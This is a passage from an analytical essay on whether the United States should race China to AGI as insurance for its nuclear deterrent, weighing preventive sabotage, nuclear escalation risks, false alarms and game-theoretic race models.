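He therefore wants the United States to tighten security at its laboratories quickly. That would make the plan more realistic, and better security is worth having even without a race. But Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme measures, such as isolating computers from outside networks and closely monitoring staff, could be expensive and might discourage talented researchers from joining.

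Even if the United States met all these conditions, racing might not give it any extra time. Suppose a careful American programme would take 48 months to reach AGI, a rushed one would take 36, and China would take 54. Racing would increase the American lead from 6 months to 18. If the United States then spent 12 months of that lead on safety, it would finish after 48 months, the same as the careful programme. It would have traded a year of work along the way for a year of safety work on very advanced AI.

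That could be a good trade if late safety work is much more valuable than early work, as people who hope to automate safety research believe. But it also depends on China not speeding up in response. If the American race led China to finish in 42 months, the United States would have at most 6 months before China caught up. It would have less total time than if it had never raced, and would still have skipped some of the early safety work.

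A lead improves safety only if the United States can later recover whatever safety it gave up to get it. The best leads come from measures that don't require rushing, such as protecting American models from theft. If the United States instead gained its lead by testing less and moving people out of safety research, it would have to catch up on that work when it had the most to lose by slowing down.

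A large American lead could also provoke the attack on data centres that Katzke and Futerman fear. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be so close that either country could lose by slowing down for safety.

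## Does racing make nuclear war more likely?

An American race to AGI could lead to nuclear war in two ways. China might attack the American project before it succeeded, and the fighting might escalate. Or China might worry so much about losing its nuclear weapons that it made them quicker and easier to fire, and then fired them by mistake. Either could happen even if AGI could not defeat a nuclear deterrent, as long as China's leaders thought it might.

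American supporters of the insurance argument think the US nuclear arsenal might not survive a rival's AGI. They should expect Chinese officials to worry about China's arsenal with at least as much reason, because it is smaller. China has about 620 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* (2026). If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of each stockpile, the United States would have 370 warheads left and China would have 62.

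### Why China might attack first

A country launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. As Katzke and Futerman argue, a country that expects a rival's ASI to overcome its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project while it still can.

By this reasoning, a race would avoid provoking an attack only if the rival failed to notice the project in time, did not believe that the winner could dominate it, or could not stop the project without losing too much. China would probably notice. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that American security will be too weak to keep China from following technical progress in American projects. He is less sure that China would understand what that progress meant, since many influential people there doubt that today's language models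 will lead to superintelligence. The risk of an attack therefore depends heavily on what China believes and on what it would lose by attacking.

Suppose China's leaders think domination and nuclear war are equally bad, and that an attack has an even chance of stopping the American project. If they see a 30 per cent chance that waiting ends in domination, attacking makes sense if the chance of starting a nuclear war is below about 18 per cent. If they see only a 5 per cent chance of domination, the limit is about 3 per cent. A secret cyberattack might be safe enough even then. But if a missile strike on American soil had a 50 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, it would make sense only to leaders who thought domination was at least 67 per cent likely.

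Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear rivals before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Japan did attack the United States in 1941. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites this as an example of a disastrous war started out of desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

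### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would disrupt the project. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run, and could go as far as attacking data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading countries are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

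China would have a reason to interfere even if it trusted American intentions, because an American superintelligence that escaped control would endanger China too.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the threat exists. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that the threat of sabotage can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible, since it only needs to expect that somebody will sabotage its project.

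They do not claim that this is safe if countries improvise it. They want governments to tell each other which AI developments would provoke which response, try mild sabotage before harsher measures, and let rivals verify what is happening in their data centres. The original proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM would weaken the insurance argument whether or not it deterred the United States. If China's threats worked, the United States would slow down or stop, and racing would not bring the victory that is supposed to protect the country. If the threats failed, the United States would face attacks on its territory. Racing would work as planned only if China never made a serious attempt to stop it, or tried and failed without starting a war.

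### Would China go through with it?

Critics have questioned almost every step of this account. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when their AI systems are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become a huge one once AI took over AI research entirely, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Supporters of racing can't easily side with the critics here, because a close race is only worth winning if a small lead can become decisive.

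Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it, so they won't need much of an excuse. That is convincing for espionage and cyberattacks, but less so for missile strikes, which a country's political leaders would have to order, probably on uncertain evidence.

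It is also unclear what would trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. Delaney points out that the United States could keep making its training runs slightly larger without giving China an obvious moment to intervene. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving China no time to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that vague limits can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how severe it would have to be, and nobody has tested the limit by taking down the power grid.

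The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a country knows when it is attacking someone else's grid, while an AI company could unknowingly cross a line by training bigger models as part of its normal business. The risk is greater if the company's own government has little idea what it is doing. A vague limit may make both sides more cautious, but it also makes such mistakes more likely.

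Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. If the United States gave up its AGI project to avoid sabotage, it would lose about as much as it would from the worst sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still slow a determined country down, make it spend money on protection, and push it towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it implies that China would repeatedly attack American laboratories, rather than that the threat of attack would keep the peace.

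Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They say poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt countries to attack whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine. They think if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". Both work at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and which funds the publication that ran their reply, so they have an interest in defending the proposal. Their point is still good, and it counts against racing even if MAIM is a bad plan.

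Delaney roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as proposed, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

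The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China seriously damages the American project and the United States does not back down. The chance of nuclear war is much lower, because the United States might just rebuild its data centres underground, but this is the situation in which nuclear war is easiest to imagine. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

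### How sabotage could turn nuclear

Delaney lists China's options from mildest to most severe. China could hack data centres or secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. It could assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at data centres and power stations. The most severe options are to use nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, or to detonate them high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country. Delaney thinks the severe options are much less likely than the mild ones, and expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

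A campaign that starts small might escalate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of MAIM's critics at RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This makes an attack less likely, but it also means that if cyberattacks failed and China's leaders still thought their country's survival was at stake, their remaining options would be much more dangerous. Delaney thinks a small number of high-altitude nuclear explosions could set American AI back by years. Chinese leaders might hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear strikes on cities, and they might be wrong.

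Hendrycks and Khoja think China would have better options than this. Data centres for the most advanced AI are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The supply chains for advanced chips are also fragile, and most AI laboratories have weak security. If they are right, China could do serious damage without missiles.

But the United States would try to fix these weaknesses, particularly if it was racing. Better security at laboratories would make theft of American models less likely, but it could also make an open attack more likely, because it would remove China's safest ways to slow the project down. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a country which hardened its project while refusing inspections would be confirming its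 hostile intentions.

Threatening to retaliate in kind might not help much either. Mueller notes that a country losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse than an attack on Chinese data centres, and carrying out that threat would bring both countries closer to a general war.

### Why China might hold back

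Attacking a nuclear power is still extremely dangerous, and governments know it. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that missile strikes on another country's civilian AI would be far outside current norms. Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as their comparison, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because the damage they would do is so obvious and leaders rarely take large risks knowingly.

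China may also prefer copying an American project to destroying it. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Bombing the laboratories would leave China with nothing new to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash study the question in more detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less tempting, apply them to AGI, and rate the danger much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. But the newsletter Import AI summarises the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and officials would have to believe in very powerful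 AI to accept the insurance argument.

The historical record is good evidence that China would not openly attack the United States over a moderate technological lead. It is weaker evidence about secret sabotage, which is harder to deter because the attacker may hope nobody can prove who did it. Mueller warns that even a small attack can grow into a large war. A conflict over Taiwan would increase the risk, since attacks on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

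The record also comes from a period when nuclear powers expected their deterrents to last. A supporter of racing can consistently say that American nuclear weapons would protect the project today, even if they might not protect the country from a Chinese AGI later. But China can make the same comparison about its own nuclear weapons. They limit how hard the United States could hit back today but might not once the United States had AGI, so if China were ever going to attack, it would do better to attack before then.

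### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese military researchers already worry about American AI. In November 2026, Chris Buckley of the New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies he had reviewed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, the researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reports in *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* (2026) that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears an attack on its weapons as soon as they start to move or leave their hiding places.

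According to Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, China has to consider whether, in an extreme case, the United States could combine AI reconnaissance, precision weapons and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. He thinks these risks weigh heavily in Chinese strategy. Western writers consider an attack combining much the same capabilities the most likely to defeat a second strike.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing suggested that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The scenario is hypothetical, and it would not shorten the missiles' flight time. But a Chinese planner who took it seriously would expect less warning in a crisis.

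The review is evidence of fear among researchers. It does not prove that AI can find hidden or mobile missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out. Military researchers are paid to think about threats, and their warnings may help justify larger budgets. Still, governments often rely on them when deciding which weapons to build.

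This fear predates the race to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation describes long-standing Chinese concern that accurate conventional weapons could destroy nuclear forces, and cites a Chinese military scholar who raised it in 2018. Better AI gives the United States another way to destroy those forces. An American promise not to race would therefore only partly calm China.

### How fear makes nuclear forces more dangerous

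A country that doubts its deterrent can build more weapons, spread them out, let more people fire them, or plan to fire them sooner. China is already doing some of this. Stanciuc reports forecasts that it will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 warheads deployed. China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine.

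More weapons are not always more dangerous. The United States would need 640 warheads to aim two at each of China's 320 new silos, which makes a disarming strike harder and might let Chinese leaders stay calmer in a crisis. But the United States may respond by building more weapons, particularly as it has to deter Russia too. La Nouvelle Tribune adds that fear of American AI could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

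Dispersing weapons and delegating launch authority protect the weapons from an attacker but weaken control over them. A warhead on a truck is more exposed to theft and accidents than one in a guarded store. If local commanders can fire without hearing from the capital, an attacker can't prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders, but a commander who loses contact because of a technical fault might think war has started.

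The riskiest of these changes is probably launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the warheads to land. It suits a country with many silos, because the enemy knows where they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that China was becoming more interested in launching under attack, after decades of a modest nuclear strategy. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, wrote in its account of the New York Times review that faster American decisions could force China to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of its whole arsenal. Other accounts of the review do not mention that choice, so it may be Al Bayan's own interpretation.

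Fear of a disarming strike makes false alarms more dangerous even if the sensors are no worse. Suppose a country's warning system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 per cent chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm. If its leaders think there is a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack that year, they should conclude that an alarm is about 9 per cent likely to be real. If they come to believe that AI has made a disarming strike practical, and raise their estimate to 1 per cent, they should conclude that the same alarm is 50 per cent likely to be real.

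Something like this judgement may have prevented a war in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An officer who believed AI had made it possible to disarm his country with a few very accurate weapons might have found that reasoning less convincing.

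AI could also cause a false alarm. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that it might amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Keeping a human in charge is less of a safeguard if that person has only a few minutes to decide and no independent way to check the information.

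Mueller doubts that wars start by accident. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that leaders start them deliberately. No false alarm has yet caused a nuclear war, which supports his view. However, a leader who fires because of a false alarm has also made a deliberate decision, and the world has had only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons. If leaders faced one serious false alarm every ten years and had a 2 per cent chance of firing each time, the chance of disaster in 20 years would be only about 4 per cent. We should therefore expect a long run without a war even if the danger is large enough to matter.

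James Fearon doubts that AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he accepts that it might still lead to more nuclear arms racing and to dangerous changes in how countries deploy and control their weapons. So these risks don't depend on the pessimists being right about submarines and missile defence. An estimate of the danger from racing to AGI should include only the extra fear that racing causes, because some of the nuclear build-up would probably happen anyway. Xi Jinping began to expand China's arsenal about ten years ago, and China would probably continue to do so even if American AI companies slowed down.

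### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks a quick but open path to AGI would be safer than a long period of uncertainty. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself, its rival can't tell whether the weapons are defensive, and both end up less safe. AI makes this worse because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see a rival's data, code or progress. She compares the situation to the period from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

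If uncertainty is the problem, reaching AGI sooner would shorten the dangerous period. Kreps also thinks AGI, once built, could make crises safer. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect a rival, warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked, and help governments form similar expectations about what would cause a war.

Moving slowly could increase the total risk, because a world that spent 30 years on the verge of AGI might have many crises. But shortening the period helps only if racing doesn't make each year much more dangerous. A 2 per cent chance of war each year adds up to about 18 per cent over ten years. If a race cut the ten years to four but raised the annual chance to 5 per cent, the total would be about the same. Miles Brundage gives a reason to expect the annual chance to rise. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic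 thinking, whereas AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

Kreps's plan depends on openness, which a race for military dominance would discourage. She acknowledges that a country that revealed its progress could lose out if its rival kept quiet, and that China might prefer secrecy. A race could therefore increase the uncertainty she wants to reduce.

AGI simulations could also be wrong. Kreps accepts that leaders might rely too heavily on them and that repeated errors could lead to escalation. In a crisis, a simulation that wrongly predicted a successful first strike would be worse than no simulation. Her argument is most persuasive if the competition is slower and more open, since she expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away and wants rivals to share standards for testing their predictions.

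### What if AGI never threatens the deterrent?

The break-even calculation includes *w*, the extra chance of a catastrophic war that racing creates, and *p*, the chance that a Chinese AGI could overcome the American deterrent. The two are related, because both rise if people come to think that AGI makes disarming strikes possible. However, *p* depends on whether that belief is correct, while *w* depends mostly on whether China's leaders share it.

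Delaney's figures imply some chance of a confrontation in which China damages the American project and the United States refuses to back down. If one in ten of these confrontations became a catastrophic war, racing would add about 1.7 percentage points of war risk. In the earlier example, where the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race and China has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI if the United States holds back, this would raise the break-even value of *p* from about 15 to about 21 per cent. If one in four became a catastrophic war, the break-even value would rise to about 30 per cent. These figures probably overstate the effect of racing, because a careful American programme might provoke some sabotage too. They also leave out launches caused by false alarms.

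If submarines stay hidden and missile defences still let warheads through, *p* could be close to zero, and racing would protect the United States from almost nothing. China might still sabotage American laboratories or put its missiles on alert, because it could not know in advance that *p* was so low. Trying to insure against the failure of its deterrent could then expose the United States to a nuclear attack that the deterrent would otherwise have prevented.

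Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily when its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the American government has less influence over how powerful AGI sounds than companies and individuals with a financial interest in exaggerating it. Supporters of racing have a similar problem, because they have to persuade Americans that AGI might end nuclear deterrence, and China's leaders will hear them too.

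## What happens when the rival reasons the same way?

If the insurance argument is a good enough reason for the United States to race to AGI, it should be a good enough reason for China too. China's leaders can't be certain that their nuclear deterrent would survive an American AGI, and they would presumably find American domination as intolerable as Americans would find Chinese domination.

This is awkward for supporters of racing, because the break-even calculation treats the chance that China builds AGI as fixed, when it depends partly on what the United States does. They can reply that China will reason this way whatever Americans do, so the United States has no choice but to race. The online post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who argue "if we don't build it, they will" are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

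### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In a trust dilemma, both sides do best by cooperating, but each prefers to defect if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to ASI is a trust dilemma. Because they think racing could lead to war, loss of control or the end of American democracy, they expect a well-informed United States to prefer a world where nobody builds ASI to one where it builds ASI first. They illustrate this with payoffs like these, where higher numbers are better:

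| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The paper's table matches its description only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a country would get 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone, and neither country would ever have a reason to race.

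This game has two stable outcomes: both countries hold back, or both race. In either case, neither country would gain by changing course alone. The United States therefore has to judge the chance, *r*, that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*r* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*, so holding back is better if *r* is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back even if it is 85 per cent sure that China is racing.

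That result comes mostly from the 10, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead, *r* would have to be more than one half. They say their analysis still holds if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and the game would still be a trust dilemma. But if mutual restraint were worth 2.1, barely more than racing alone, the United States would need to be about 91 per cent sure of China before holding back, and few governments are ever that sure of a rival.

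### What nuclear deterrence changes

A country that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in this game, 0, because it ends up at its rival's mercy. A secure nuclear deterrent would make that outcome less bad. If holding back alone were worth 0.5, the threshold for *r* would fall from one in nine to one in seventeen. If it were worth 1 or more, the United States would have no reason to race even if China were certain to race.

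Holding back alone can plausibly be worth 1 or more only if one country racing is much less dangerous than two, because nuclear weapons offer no protection against a Chinese AGI that escapes control. Suppose it is worth 1.2 if the American deterrent survives and 0 if it fails. The United States then has no reason to race as long as the chance of failure is below about 17 per cent. Above that, its best choice depends on what it expects China to do. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent and mutual restraint is worth 3, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 29 per cent likely to do the same.

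Doubt about deterrence can therefore directly drive both countries to race. China's leaders will make the same calculation about their own weapons, and they will be less willing to hold back if they think American doubts will lead the United States to race. Each country benefits when the other trusts its own deterrent, so an American government that wants China to hold back should want Chinese leaders to trust that their submarines can deter an attack.

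### How each country responds to the other

The simple game assumes that each country chooses without knowing what the other will do. In practice, a race would take years and each country would watch the other. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the United States, and China has a 60 per cent chance of racing if the United States holds back but a 95 per cent chance if it races. Holding back is then worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.05. If China's chance of racing were 60 per cent either way, racing would be worth 1.4, more than holding back. Someone who ignores China's response could therefore recommend racing when the United States would do better to hold back.

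A country that is behind might instead respond to its rival's restraint by racing, because it sees a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this possibility "Subversion". Suppose the leading country would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, luck plays only a small part, the winner takes everything, and *C*, the cost of an uncontrolled ASI in their model, is 2. Under their formulas, the leader should pause even if its rival races, because it would still win about 62 per cent of the time and would avoid the risks of racing. But the rival should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

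This is a problem for anyone who hopes that American restraint would be enough to make China hold back. It also undermines the insurance argument, because the leading country in this example should hold back even though it knows its rival won't. A comfortable lead is a reason to be careful, so supporters of racing who say the United States is well ahead of China can't also assume that it has to race as if the two were level.

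### The models in which racing wins

Researchers who model the race disagree mainly about whether a country does better by racing alone than it does when both sides hold back. If it does, and holding back alone is worse than both racing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust doesn't help.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes this condition explicit. In its game, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both incur a shared penalty, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

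A country that accelerates while the other keeps to the baseline has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the cost, and has the same two stable outcomes as a trust dilemma if the cost is larger. Despite the paper's title, Abraham and colleagues don't conclude that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma.

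Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are a special case of this game, with a gain of 1 and a shared cost of 9. When mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the gain is still 1 but the cost is 2. A country should hold back if the chance that its rival will too is greater than the gain divided by the cost, which gives the same thresholds of one in nine and one in two. If the gain is larger than the cost, a country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will. However, Katzke and Futerman use "restraint" to mean that nobody builds ASI, while Abraham and colleagues use it to mean that both countries develop AGI at a normal pace and one of them still comes second.

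Their game has no separate term for nuclear weapons, but a deterrent that protected the loser would raise *B* and make racing less attractive. Suppose *A* is 100, *x* is 0.3 and the shared cost is 10. Let *B* be 80 if the loser's deterrent holds and 0 if it fails. If the deterrent is certain to hold, the gain from racing is 4, and a country should hold back if its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. A 12 per cent chance of failure raises that threshold to about 59 per cent. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of failure passes 37.5 per cent. With these numbers, being unable to rule out failure makes trust harder but isn't enough to make racing the right choice whatever China does.

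But the shared cost may not stay at 10. An AGI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent would probably also be harder to control and more dangerous if it escaped. If this raised the cost to 25, the game would again be a trust dilemma, even if the deterrent was certain to fail. Abraham and colleagues treat the rewards and the cost as independent, but acknowledge that linking them could change what countries should do.

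They also study a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Countries can sometimes cooperate even when the gain from winning is larger than the shared cost, provided they earn more along the way by developing carefully. Suppose the gain exceeds the cost by 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. Cooperation is therefore easiest while AGI still seems far off. But careful development may not earn more at all, since companies that release better models sooner may make more money. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a similar set of games and finds that risks which build up over time could also create conditions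 for cooperation.

The size of the winner's advantage matters in much the same way in Roussel and colleagues' model. For equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, the game is a trust dilemma when *C* is between the two thresholds given earlier, about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, perhaps because its deterrent still works, the range moves down to between 0.8 and 5.9. Restraint would then make sense at a lower level of fear of an uncontrolled ASI.

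### Does waiting offer any protection?

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger case that countries will race. As discussed earlier, its reasoning is that waiting can't protect a country from a disaster caused by its rival's AGI.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 if it works safely, has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −200 to each country, and costs 10 to deploy. Deploying first is then worth −60. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −100, because the country that waits gets none of the benefits and faces the same chance of disaster. Both countries therefore rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same reasoning to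 argue that both countries are compelled to race even though they know the technology is unsafe.

The calculation compares going first with going second, and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If both countries waited, each would get 0, which is better than −60. So the disaster cancels out of the comparison only if the rival is going to deploy anyway. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a trust dilemma, a pause can work without changing the payoffs, as long as each country is convinced that the other will keep to it. Tan also accepts that a leading country would go back to weighing the risks normally if it were sure that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time.

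His argument is much more convincing near the end of a race. If China were weeks away from deploying a dangerous AGI, American restraint would do little to prevent a disaster. Tan also warns that a lagging country might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it learned that its rival was almost ready.

The conclusion also depends on the second country getting almost nothing. In the example, going second is better if that country gets more than 40 per cent of the benefits of a safe AGI. A working nuclear deterrent, which Tan assumes away, could keep that country independent, but independence might not be worth 40 per cent of those benefits.

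Tan adds that a country will be even keener to go first if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Both countries can believe this, although at least one must be wrong. In the example, a country that believed it was 20 percentage points less likely than its rival to cause a disaster would gain another 40 by deploying first. This bonus grows with the severity of the disaster. A serious AI accident could therefore speed up the race if each government reacted by trusting its own engineers more than the other side's.

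*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Pausing always makes a country less secure if its rival continues, so both countries reduce safety work to the minimum. The paper leaves the cost of losing control of AI out of the formula because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one. The formula may accurately describe how some governments think, but it is a poor guide to what they should do because it omits the main reason not to race.

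### Is China racing?

If the race is a trust dilemma, much depends on how likely China is to hold back. China's public behaviour makes Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

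Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind this story comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. American AI companies do benefit if the government believes it has to beat China, because they can use that belief to argue against regulation. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

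Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be focusing on using AI widely, while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models. If so, China would still be a serious economic competitor, but the United States wouldn't need to race to AGI to keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line, and nobody talks about a race to a particular GDP.

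But some evidence suggests that China is racing too. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute cited this announcement to argue that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Tan describes the two countries as already in a full-blown arms race, and points to China's state-backed data centre programme and its policy of prioritising AI sovereignty.

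The data centres are weak evidence, because China would need them for ordinary AI as well. Alibaba's roadmap is stronger evidence, because its stated goal is superintelligence. It is a company's plan and doesn't show that the Chinese government wants to use superintelligence to dominate the world. But private companies are doing most of the work in the United States, so anyone who counts their efforts as an American race should count Alibaba's as part of a Chinese one. If Alibaba succeeded, the Chinese government could probably take control of the result.

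China could also be racing in secret. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that it is, and thinks China's public behaviour would certainly look as it does now if it weren't racing and would have an even chance of looking this way if it were. The analyst should then lower their estimate of the chance of a secret race to one in three. The remaining two in three chance that China is holding back is enough to justify restraint if mutual restraint is worth 10 or 3, but not if it is worth only 2.1.

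What China is doing now is weak evidence of how it would respond to an all-out American race. But the United States can hold back while China appears to be doing the same, and reconsider if that changes. The danger is that it might notice the change too late. Pimpale estimates that the American lead is seven months. If China began to advance twice as fast as the United States, it would close a lead of that size in seven months. The safety of waiting therefore depends on how well the United States can detect a Chinese race within that time.

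## Are there cheaper ways to cover the same risk?

Racing to AGI is only one way to reduce the danger that a Chinese AGI would defeat the American nuclear deterrent. The United States could also strengthen the deterrent, stay close to the frontier of AI without trying to finish first, reach agreements with China, or wait for clearer signs of danger. Supporters of racing have to compare it with these options, not just with doing nothing.

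### Protecting the deterrent directly

The United States could spend more on the weapons and networks that an attacker would have to defeat. Much of this work doesn't need advanced AI. The navy can keep more submarines at sea, make new ones quieter and release decoys that sound like them. Engineers can disconnect critical computers from outside networks and add backup links that don't share the same flaws.

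AI would help most with auditing the nuclear command network (NC3). A team could use it to search the software for flaws and simulate attacks, then fix the flaws they find. The defender has an advantage because it can give its AI the source code and network plans, which an attacker would have to steal or guess. A weaker AI with full access might therefore find most of the flaws that a stronger one could find from outside. But people would still have to make the repairs while keeping the network running, and they would have to protect the full list of flaws, which an attacker could use.

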